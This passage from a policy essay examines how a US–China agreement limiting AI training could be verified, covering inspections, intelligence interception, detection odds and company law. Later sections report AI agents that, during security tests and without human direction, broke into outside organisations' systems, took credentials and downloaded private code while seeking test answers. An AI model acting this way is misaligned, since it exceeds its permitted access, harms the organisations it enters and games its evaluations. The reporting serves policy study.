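or about a week. They would need about two years to reach the ban. But a hidden cluster of 200 chips could pass the 10²⁴ ceiling in about two months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. An engineer's email might be one of the few signs of a 200-chip site, so a government would be tempted to read it.

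### Who would do the checking

A new international body, the Coalition Technical Body, would track chips, run inspections and keep a list of approved training methods. An Executive Council would oversee it, and the council's first members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. Before any training run that needed approval, the developer would have to submit its training code and give the body's staff supervised access to its data. The developer would thus show a rival country some of the secrets it most wants to protect from hackers.

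Alongside the Technical Body, the United States and China would each run its own verification effort, built on its intelligence services. Scher and colleagues believe both countries would insist on reaching their own conclusions, and they did not want to hamper existing intelligence gathering. The body would have to give both efforts everything it received or produced, including inspection results.

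This is close to the opposite of the rule the UN adopted for Iraq after the UNSCOM scandal, under which inspectors could receive intelligence but not supply it. Under the draft, each country's intelligence services would receive what inspectors found in the other's data centres. Another article allows a party, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb a project if it has credible evidence that the project violates the agreement. The inspectors' reports could help that party choose targets, which is the danger Coe and Vaynman's security requirement is meant to address.

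The draft also allows up to 20 short-notice "challenge inspections" a year in each country. The host would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence. Denying the accused country a vote would reduce that dependence.

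### Would the draft protect reading a laboratory's email?

The US–Soviet agreements of 1972 left "national technical means" undefined. The draft repeats their promise not to interfere with such means, but defines them to include "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal), and other remote-sensing capabilities" used for verification. An intelligence agency could take "cyber" and "signals" as permission to break into a laboratory's mail server. The draft's article on verification supports this reading, since under it the parties would be expected to use their intelligence services.

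Other parts of the text support the opposite reading. The words "other remote-sensing capabilities" suggest that everything on the list is a kind of remote sensing, which usually means measuring something from a distance, such as the heat of a building. "Signals" could then mean emissions from machines. The parties must also follow generally recognised principles of international law, and lawyers disagree about whether these allow a government to hack a foreign company.

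The definition seems to cover reading messages, because it is hard to see what "cyber" adds if it excludes entering computers. But a government could deny this in good faith, and the two parties might sign with opposite views of what it covers.

If hacking a laboratory counts as national technical means, a company that removed foreign intruders from its email might be interfering with verification. The draft also repeats the 1972 ban on deliberate concealment, which could make encrypted email a violation. It omits the 1972 sentence that exempted existing construction practices, so a laboratory could not easily defend its encryption as an existing practice.

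The parties could avoid the problem by protecting satellites, sensors and agreed devices from interference while stating that each side remains free to secure its people's communications. Each government could still try to read the other's messages and block attempts to read its own. The United States and the Soviet Union behaved much like this during the Cold War, when Americans listened to Soviet leaders' car telephones and the Soviets encrypted the calls.

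### Intelligence as one of six layers

Baker and colleagues count national intelligence among their six layers of verification because in principle it could do the whole job. They use "layer" for a set of similar methods that can complete all four tasks of verification:

- confirm that operators described their declared work accurately
- confirm that this work followed the rules
- make sure that declared chips did nothing else on a large scale
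- make sure that nobody has a large undeclared cluster

A power meter can help with the third task but cannot find a hidden building. A stolen file or an intercepted call might help with any of the tasks.

Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national intelligence agencies, which have had decades to build their capabilities. An international agency with authority to spy would expose its members to new risks. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China, which each have their own reasons to watch the other, but they would still have to decide whether to believe what either reported. A violator could also hide from foreign intelligence by confining the prohibited work to a small group of vetted people and watching them closely.

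The inspected country would have to consent to most versions of the other five layers.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | AI chips sign a record of what they ran | Hackers have broken similar features, and existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices log a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
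| Power meters and other sensors | Analysts compare a data centre's energy use with its declared work | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie convincingly |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff get a safe way to report violations | Loyal or frightened staff may stay silent |

Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soon, but the three technical layers need much more research before they could withstand a determined state. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready, for example by letting inspectors count chips and install cameras.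 The draft agreement has a harsher fallback for chips whose use nobody can verify: the owner must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off, which requires no access to anyone's code or email.

Baker and colleagues' findings apply to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, while the draft regulates clusters of 17. Even six working layers might not detect a violation involving a few hundred chips.

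Interviews and whistleblower programmes come closest to replacing interception, because they also draw on what staff know. The draft would let US and Chinese officials interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. It would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop staff from reporting violations, and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. But it would let a researcher's own government oversee the interview. If that government ordered the violation, the researcher may not speak freely in front of its official, whereas interception can catch what people tell each other when they think no outsider is listening.

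### Fewer people to overhear

All of these methods work better when a violation requires many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three models. OpenAI's GPT-4 had 287, including 85 "core" contributors. Meta's Llama 3 had 529, including 222 core contributors, and Google's Gemini had 1,254, including 712. Scher and colleagues found 470 names for GPT-5 but only 199 for DeepSeek-V3 and 168 for Kimi K2, both Chinese models. Companies define contributors differently, and the lists probably leave out people who could also reveal a violation, such as those who build data centres.

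A simple formula shows why the numbers matter. If each of n people has the same independent chance p of revealing the project in a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5 per cent, an invented value, the chance of exposure is about 76 per cent for a project with 287 people, 35 per cent for one with 85, and less than 10 per cent for one with 20. A government that needed only 20 people could also choose the most loyal ones, which would lower p.

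Automation could shrink projects in this way. If AI systems write the code and run the experiments, fewer engineers will know about a violation or email each other about it. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers, construction workers and those who oversee the AI. They also suggest that developers could train the AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove this training, but whoever removed it would know about the violation and might reveal it.

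Automation also makes it harder to separate human messages from machine data. Two AI agents working on a training run may exchange messages in plain English that no person wrote or read. A promise to protect "internal communications" might cover these messages, although an inspector would learn more about the run from them than from most of the staff's email. The parties could exclude them from the promise and let inspectors examine them under agreed rules.

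### How much detection interception adds

Suppose that three checks, such as inspections, interviews and power meters, have chances of 50, 40 and 30 per cent of catching a particular violation. These numbers, like the others in this calculation, are invented. If the checks are independent, so that the failure of one does not make the others more likely to fail, the chance that all three miss the violation is

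0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

Together they catch it 79 per cent of the time. Now add interception with a 40 per cent chance of success. The chance of escape falls to

0.21 × 0.6 = 0.126

and detection rises to about 87 per cent. If the parties give up interception but improve the first check from 50 to 70 per cent, the chance of escape is

0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.126

which gives the same result. The parties could also spread the improvement across all three checks, by raising them to about 58, 49 and 41 per cent.

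In practice the checks would not be independent, because the same precautions defeat several of them. A project with 20 loyal staff in an unmarked building is harder to find through interviews, whistleblowers or interception. Suppose that half of violations are careless and half are careful, and that the three checks catch 80, 70 and 55 per cent of the careless ones but 20, 10 and 5 per cent of the careful ones. On average the checks still catch 50, 40 and 30 per cent of violations, but together they catch only 64 per cent, because careful violators usually escape all three.

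The value of interception then depends on which violators it catches. Throughout the table, it catches an average of 40 per cent of violations. In the last column, the improved first check catches an average of 70 per cent, and in the two rows with dependent checks it catches 95 per cent of careless violations and 45 per cent of careful ones.

| Assumption | Three checks | With interception | With a better first check instead |
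|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 79 per cent | 87 per cent | 87 per cent |
| Interception catches 70 per cent of careless violations and 10 per cent of careful ones | 64 per cent | 69 per cent | 76 per cent |
| Interception catches 30 per cent of careless violations and 50 per cent of careful ones | 64 per cent | 82 per cent | 76 per cent |

The middle row is probably closer to how a determined government would behave. Japan kept the plans of its largest battleships off the radio in the 1930s, and American codebreakers learned almost nothing about them. But the bottom row is also possible, because a violator knows which checks it has agreed to and can prepare for them, but may not know that someone is reading its email.

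The calculation also assumes that every check applies to the violation. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose the route where detection is least likely, so a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Taps and power meters in declared data centres cannot find an undeclared one. Suppose that inspections of suspected sites have a 20 per cent chance of finding it, whistleblowers have a 30 per cent chance, and no other agreed check can find it. Together they would find it 44 per cent of the time, and interception with a 40 per cent chance of success would raise this to 66 per cent. If inspections did not improve, whistleblowers would need a 58 per cent success rate to achieve the same result without interception. Agreed checks can therefore replace interception only if they cover hidden sites.

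More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly signals a violation in 5 per cent of years, three independent checks give at least one false alarm in about 14 per cent of years, and four do so in about 19 per cent. Inspectors can follow up a strange meter reading with another visit, but a government that has misread a private message may be unable to ask about it without revealing its source.

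### Deterrence and the case for keeping every spy out

Some strategists want governments to see into rival projects whether or not there is an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, argue that a country close to dominating through AI would threaten its rivals' survival, and that the rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded, first through covert hacking and if necessary by attacking its data centres. If every country expects this, each has a reason not to race for dominance. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

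A government can sabotage a project only if it learns about the project in time, so this form of deterrence depends on espionage. A promise not to read a laboratory's messages would weaken this deterrence, especially against advances in algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. The draft agreement's provision for sabotage and military strikes has a similar weakness.

Spying for deterrence also makes the spied-on country less secure. The information that lets a government stop a dangerous project would also let it cripple or steal from a lawful one. Intercepted messages can mislead too. In 1930 the British mistook an old telegram from a Japanese admiral for part of a current plan to wreck the London conference. A similar mistake about an AI project could lead to an attack on a lawful data centre. Deterrence would be safer if each government could also use inspections to show that it was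 not racing.

The main argument for keeping every spy out is that spies could steal model weights. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the result of a training run without doing any training, so a limit on training would not prevent the theft. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term, if export controls on AI chips and very strong security around model weights preserved its lead. It could then control frontier development through domestic law. But China would have no say in this arrangement and would have strong reasons to keep spying.

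A laboratory that kept out thieves would also keep out spies looking for violations, so the rival would lose interception as a check even if it had never promised to give it up. Governments that intend to secure their laboratories should therefore not design an agreement that depends on spying to detect violations. Better security can also help with verification. If a model's weights cannot leave a data centre, inspectors can monitor how people use the model by watching that one site.

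### A promise limited to negotiators and inspectors

Neither deterrence nor the search for secret training requires governments to read much of negotiators' or inspectors' mail. A narrower promise could cover these people alone. Each government would agree not to intercept the messages of the other delegation, including its instructions from home and its lawyers' advice, or those of the Technical Body's staff, and not to ask an ally to do so. Timor-Leste requested a similar commitment about allies in its case against Australia. The draft's articles on verification and on the Technical Body include no such protection.

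This promise would reduce detection only slightly and might even improve it. A country that read the inspectors' plans could move its chips before the 24-hour notice began. If such warnings cut the first check's chance of success from 50 to 25 per cent, the three independent checks in the calculation would together catch about 69 per cent of violations instead of 79. That drop is larger than the one from giving up interception in the independent case.

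The promise would also help to protect whistleblowers, whose names might appear in the Technical Body's messages. But the draft would have to change first, because it requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities and also forbids it to "filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". Read literally, the second rule could require the body to send a Chinese engineer's report of a secret training run to the Chinese government, which would then have no need to intercept it.

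Inspectors could also abuse the protection. In Iraq, American technicians hid antennas in equipment that was supposed to carry pictures from UN cameras. If a government sent intelligence officers as inspectors, a broad promise might protect the messages they used for spying. The parties could limit the promise to messages about the inspectors' official work and insist on examining their equipment.

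For negotiators, the promise would leave a gap like the one in the Court's order for Timor-Leste, because a rival could still read what ministers told each other about the lowest terms they would accept.

The narrower promise would be as hard to enforce as the wider ones, since each side would keep it only if a breach were likely enough to be discovered. Delegations and inspectors would still need strong encryption and secure rooms. The promise would mainly give the victim a clear violation to complain about if a leak exposed the spying.

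### US–China diplomacy in 2026

The United States and China have not announced any terms for verifying limits on AI. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. Trump hosted Xi at the White House that day. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the summit formally launched the dialogue but left the two countries' competition over technology unresolved.

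The governments also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced both steps in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on the summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, quotes nearly identical wording from the two sides, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about the kind of system the draft agreement would prevent.

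The dialogue's purpose is to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. The incident channel could help in an emergency, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Even a well-designed channel would carry only what a government chose to send. An honest government could use it to explain a suspicious event, but the other side would need separate evidence to confirm the explanation.

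Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to China shortly before the meeting.

The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen 2026). Such a commitment would be even harder to verify than a limit on training. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it cannot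 show whether an officer considered a target or simply approved a computer's choice. The best evidence would be in military orders and logs, which both governments guard closely.

The talks have not yet produced any inspectors for the narrower promise to protect, but each delegation already has instructions that the other would like to read. The two governments could therefore adopt the part of the promise that covers negotiators before they agree on anything else.

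## AI companies as targets and as possible interceptors

US law already forbids AI companies from reading each other's messages, so a promise between two of them would add little. But the law leaves US intelligence agencies free to read foreign companies' messages, and it does little to deter foreign agencies from reading those of American companies. In 2026, AI also began to change interception. Models found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption, and AI agents broke into other organisations' systems without anyone ordering them to.

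### What US and Chinese law forbid

Three federal statutes cover most ways of spying on a competitor. The Wiretap Act of 1968, which Congress extended to email in 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a message, or to use one knowing it was intercepted illegally. Courts have mostly applied it to messages in transit. A company that copied old emails from a competitor's server would more clearly break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids entering a computer without authorisation to obtain information. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes the theft of trade secrets by any means, including bribing an employee. Its maximum prison sentence is ten years for ordinary commercial theft and fifteen for theft meant to benefit a foreign government.

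Victims can also sue, and a court can make the defendant hand over its internal documents. Governments that suspect each other of spying rarely have such a way to find out. Two companies could sign a contract that set a fixed penalty for spying and let each examine the other's security logs. The contract would make a breach easier to prove, but it would forbid almost nothing that isn't already a crime.

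These laws make exceptions for the US government. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not prohibit lawfully authorised work by US intelligence agencies, and the Wiretap Act leaves foreign intelligence collection to separate rules. An American agency can therefore read a Chinese laboratory's email without breaking either statute, while an American company that did the same on its own initiative would risk prosecution.

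Chinese law has a similar structure. The constitution protects the privacy of correspondence, except where state security or a criminal investigation requires otherwise. The criminal law punishes breaking into computers and stealing trade secrets, and since 2021 it has separately punished obtaining trade secrets for foreign organisations. But the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work and keep what they know of it secret. Chinese officials deny that this obliges companies to spy abroad. Even so, a Chinese AI company could hardly make a credible promise never to help its government intercept an American company's messages. American companies have a milder version of this problem, because US law has let intelligence agencies compel communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages.

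A promise between the two governments would therefore have to cover their companies too, and bar each government from asking a company to do what the government's own agencies had promised not to do.

State agencies are probably the most serious threat to an AI company's messages, since they have the most skill and the least fear of prosecution. In October 2026 the NSA, the FBI and others warned that hackers linked to the Chinese government were targeting sensitive data. Less capable outsiders sometimes get in as well. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, described reports that a handful of people had been using a restricted Anthropic model since its launch that April, through a contractor's system. They reportedly gained access to the model and not to anyone's email, but a contractor's system could also give intruders access to a company's messages.

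### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the company published the attack in July 2026. A digital signature is a number, calculated with a secret key, that lets anyone check who sent a message or a piece of software. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

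Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work on HAWK took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. HAWK depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but nobody knew whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together, and one rejected the crucial idea too early before another found out how to use it.

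For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected cost of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. That is a reduction by a factor of

2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶, or about 67 million

Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but users would need keys twice as long to get the security HAWK's designers intended. As *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, anyone could check the result within hours by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing that it recovered keys and signed chosen messages.

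Someone who recovers a signing key can impersonate its owner but cannot use it to decrypt the owner's messages, which are encrypted with other keys. They could still use the signing key to pose as a mail server at the start of a new connection and read whatever the victim then sent. This requires control of the line at that moment and does not expose conversations recorded earlier. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no one's messages.

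Anthropic's other result concerned AES, a cipher that scrambles the content of messages across the internet. The model sped up the best known attack on a weakened version, which has 7 of the usual 10 scrambling rounds, by a factor of between 200 and 800. But the attack requires the target to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ texts of the attacker's choosing, far more than anyone could collect, and the full cipher is unaffected. The model found the method in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct.

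### The weaknesses disclosed in December

Findings announced in December 2026 may matter more for interception. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that they had told the US government, that they would not publish their methods, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

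By then the NSA had asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research, and all three did, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources. Anthropic's pause began in October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) found it unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement announces no pause and endorses the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

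None of this means that governments can now read everyone's email. ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the US bodies responsible for cyber policy, codebreaking and protecting civilian networks, said on 2 December that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Independent experts consulted for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) also saw no evidence that AI had cracked encryption.

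The government has not named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues available by 4 December. The head of Cloudflare, an internet security company briefed by the government, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a common elliptic curve, was "broken", though cryptographers use that word for any attack that beats the intended security, even an impractical one.

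If the clues about elliptic curves are right, the distinction between forging and reading is less reassuring. Computers use these curves both to sign messages and to agree on the secret key that encrypts a conversation. An interceptor who could work out that key from a recording could read the whole conversation, even if it took place years ago. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available."

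A promise not to intercept would have to deal with these recordings. If interception means obtaining the content of a message, an agency that stores encrypted traffic it cannot yet read has arguably not intercepted anything. It could keep the promise for five years and then read everything it had stored. The parties could close this gap by banning the bulk recording of each other's traffic and the later decryption of anything recorded before the promise, though neither side could check that the other had deleted its archive.

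Better codebreaking would also lower the chance that a breach is discovered, on which the promise depends in the repeated game described earlier. An intruder in a mail server may leave traces that a security team can find, but an agency that breaks a recorded message on its own computers leaves no traces on the victim's. The British likewise left no traces when they read Stimson's telegrams in 1930.

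A codebreaker's gains are limited. Like the plans of Japan's largest battleships, many of a laboratory's internal messages may never cross a line that an interceptor can reach. Stealing passwords will often be easier than breaking encryption with new mathematics. Companies can also change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. That would protect new messages, but not those that someone has already intercepted and stored.

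The US government's response could make a promise harder for other countries to believe. According to Geo News, the NSA is considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant AI-assisted codebreaking result, and another that would require security clearances for sensitive work. The defensive case for this is reasonable, since US intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' discoveries. But the NSA reads foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so a Chinese negotiator would have to assume that whatever American companies found would reach the agency that the promise was supposed to restrain. Soghoian doubts that the restrictions would even protect national security, because foreign companies could do the same research.

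### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, had entered outside systems during security tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that took actions "that no human directed" and, among other things, obtained credentials to the messaging platform of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also downloaded four private code repositories and that Meta has made a similar disclosure about its own models.

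Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Nobody detected the intrusions at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other firms* (2026). Anthropic found them later by reviewing its test records.

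A promise not to intercept would protect private code and the keys to a company's conversations. OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face by 11 July, were looking for the answers to a test, but a victim would have seen only a break-in from a competitor's computers. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, it might well have suspected an American intelligence operation. OpenAI could not have reassured the laboratory at first, because it did not know what its agents were doing. It connected them to the intrusion only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

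It can also be unclear who broke the promise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing it. An American company had built the model, but a British agency was running it with the usual safeguards off and had deliberately given it internet access. A promise between the United States and China would not obviously cover such a case.

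Existing law offers little help, because the Wiretap Act and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punish intentional acts. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a company intended an intrusion it learned about afterwards. The US–China pledge of 2015 has the same weakness because it uses the word "knowingly".

The parties could instead make each side responsible for whatever its agents do. The SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill, would apply this approach to damages by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

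Strict responsibility has a cost if any breach ends the promise. Suppose that each of two parties has a 5 per cent chance a year of an accidental intrusion that the other discovers. The chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

so the promise would last about ten years on average, even if neither side ever ordered any spying. If the chance is 20 per cent each, it would last less than three years. These percentages are invented, but several companies made such disclosures within weeks of each other, so the true risk may not be small.

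Forgiving every accident would be worse, because a government could blame a deliberate operation on an agent. In the earlier game's basic example, the promise held if the chance of discovering a breach was at least 0.11 per period. Suppose the chance is 0.15, but the government persuades others to excuse half of its discovered breaches as accidents. The effective chance is then 0.075, which is below the threshold, so the government gains more by cheating than by keeping the promise.

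A workable rule would probably treat an intrusion that no one ordered as a breach, but reduce the penalty if the company met strict conditions. It would have to tell the victim within a few days, seal or delete what the agent took, and let outsiders examine the agent's instructions and records. OpenAI did some of this. It published a technical report, and two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the models' behaviour. Records of an agent's instructions and written reasoning can help show whether a person told it to break in, and human hackers rarely leave such evidence. But the company keeps the records and could alter them, so an outside body would need to hold a copy from the start.

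### Testing by consent

AI companies can learn about rivals' models without breaking into their systems. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the two companies ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models in the summer of 2025. The companies checked for invented facts and for misalignment, which is when a model does not do what its builders want.

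OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated misuse. The finding about o3 is easier to believe because it was unflattering to Anthropic. The exercise shows that direct competitors can examine each other's products and publish the results, good and bad.

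The 2025 exercise could not have shown whether either company was training something in secret. A tester who sends questions to a finished model learns how that model behaves, but not what else the developer is training or how many chips it is using. The developer also chooses which models to offer. The main model behind the Hugging Face incident was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. A repeat of the exercise with only public models would have missed all of these models.

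In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a voluntary agreement to give a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. VandeHei reports that the NSA also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This access may tell the US government a good deal about its own companies, but it does little to reassure the Chinese government, which sees neither the tests nor the results and has no reason to trust an intelligence agency's account of them.

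The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Working there every day, they could notice a training run that nobody had submitted for testing. As of 4 December 2026, the act was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and Transformer notes that most of its measures would take 18 months to start even if Congress passed it. The evaluators would answer only to the US government, so an agreement with China would need a version in which foreign or international staff could confirm the evaluators' findings.

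Employees could report what evaluators miss. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some staff of large AI developers when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. This protection is narrower than a treaty would need, because an engineer who revealed a secret but apparently safe training run might not qualify, even if the run broke an international limit.

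| Check | What outsiders can learn | Could it reveal secret training? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals test each other's public models | How finished models behave | No | OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 |
| Government tests before release | How submitted models behave | Rarely, since the company chooses what to submit | Voluntary agreements since 2024 |
| Evaluators inside companies | Daily work at known sites | Yes, but not at hidden sites | Discussion draft in the US Congress |
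| Protected whistleblowers | Whatever an employee knows | Yes, if someone who knows is willing to speak | Limited protection in California since 2026 |

### What rivals may tell each other

Competition law limits how far companies can check one another directly. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and US courts have sometimes found that competitors broke it just by exchanging sensitive information such as prices or production plans. For AI companies, sensitive information would include training schedules, chip purchases and release dates. A rival would need these, among other facts, to confirm that nobody was training in secret. The European Union and China have similar laws.

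The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A promise not to hack each other should be safe, because the companies would give up only illegal conduct. Publishing safety tests of public models is probably safe too. A joint pledge to train smaller models is much riskier, since a court might see it as competitors agreeing to hold back better products. The companies could argue that the limit prevented a disaster, but US courts have been reluctant to accept public safety as an excuse for competing less.

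Government action would remove much of this difficulty. If a law or treaty set the limit, companies would be obeying it instead of making a private agreement, and Congress could expressly permit the exchanges of information needed to check compliance.

An independent auditor could reduce how much information companies exchange. Each company would give the auditor its chip records and training logs, and the auditor would tell the others only whether that company had stayed within the limit. The auditor would then hold several companies' secrets in one place, which would make its email an attractive target for intelligence agencies.
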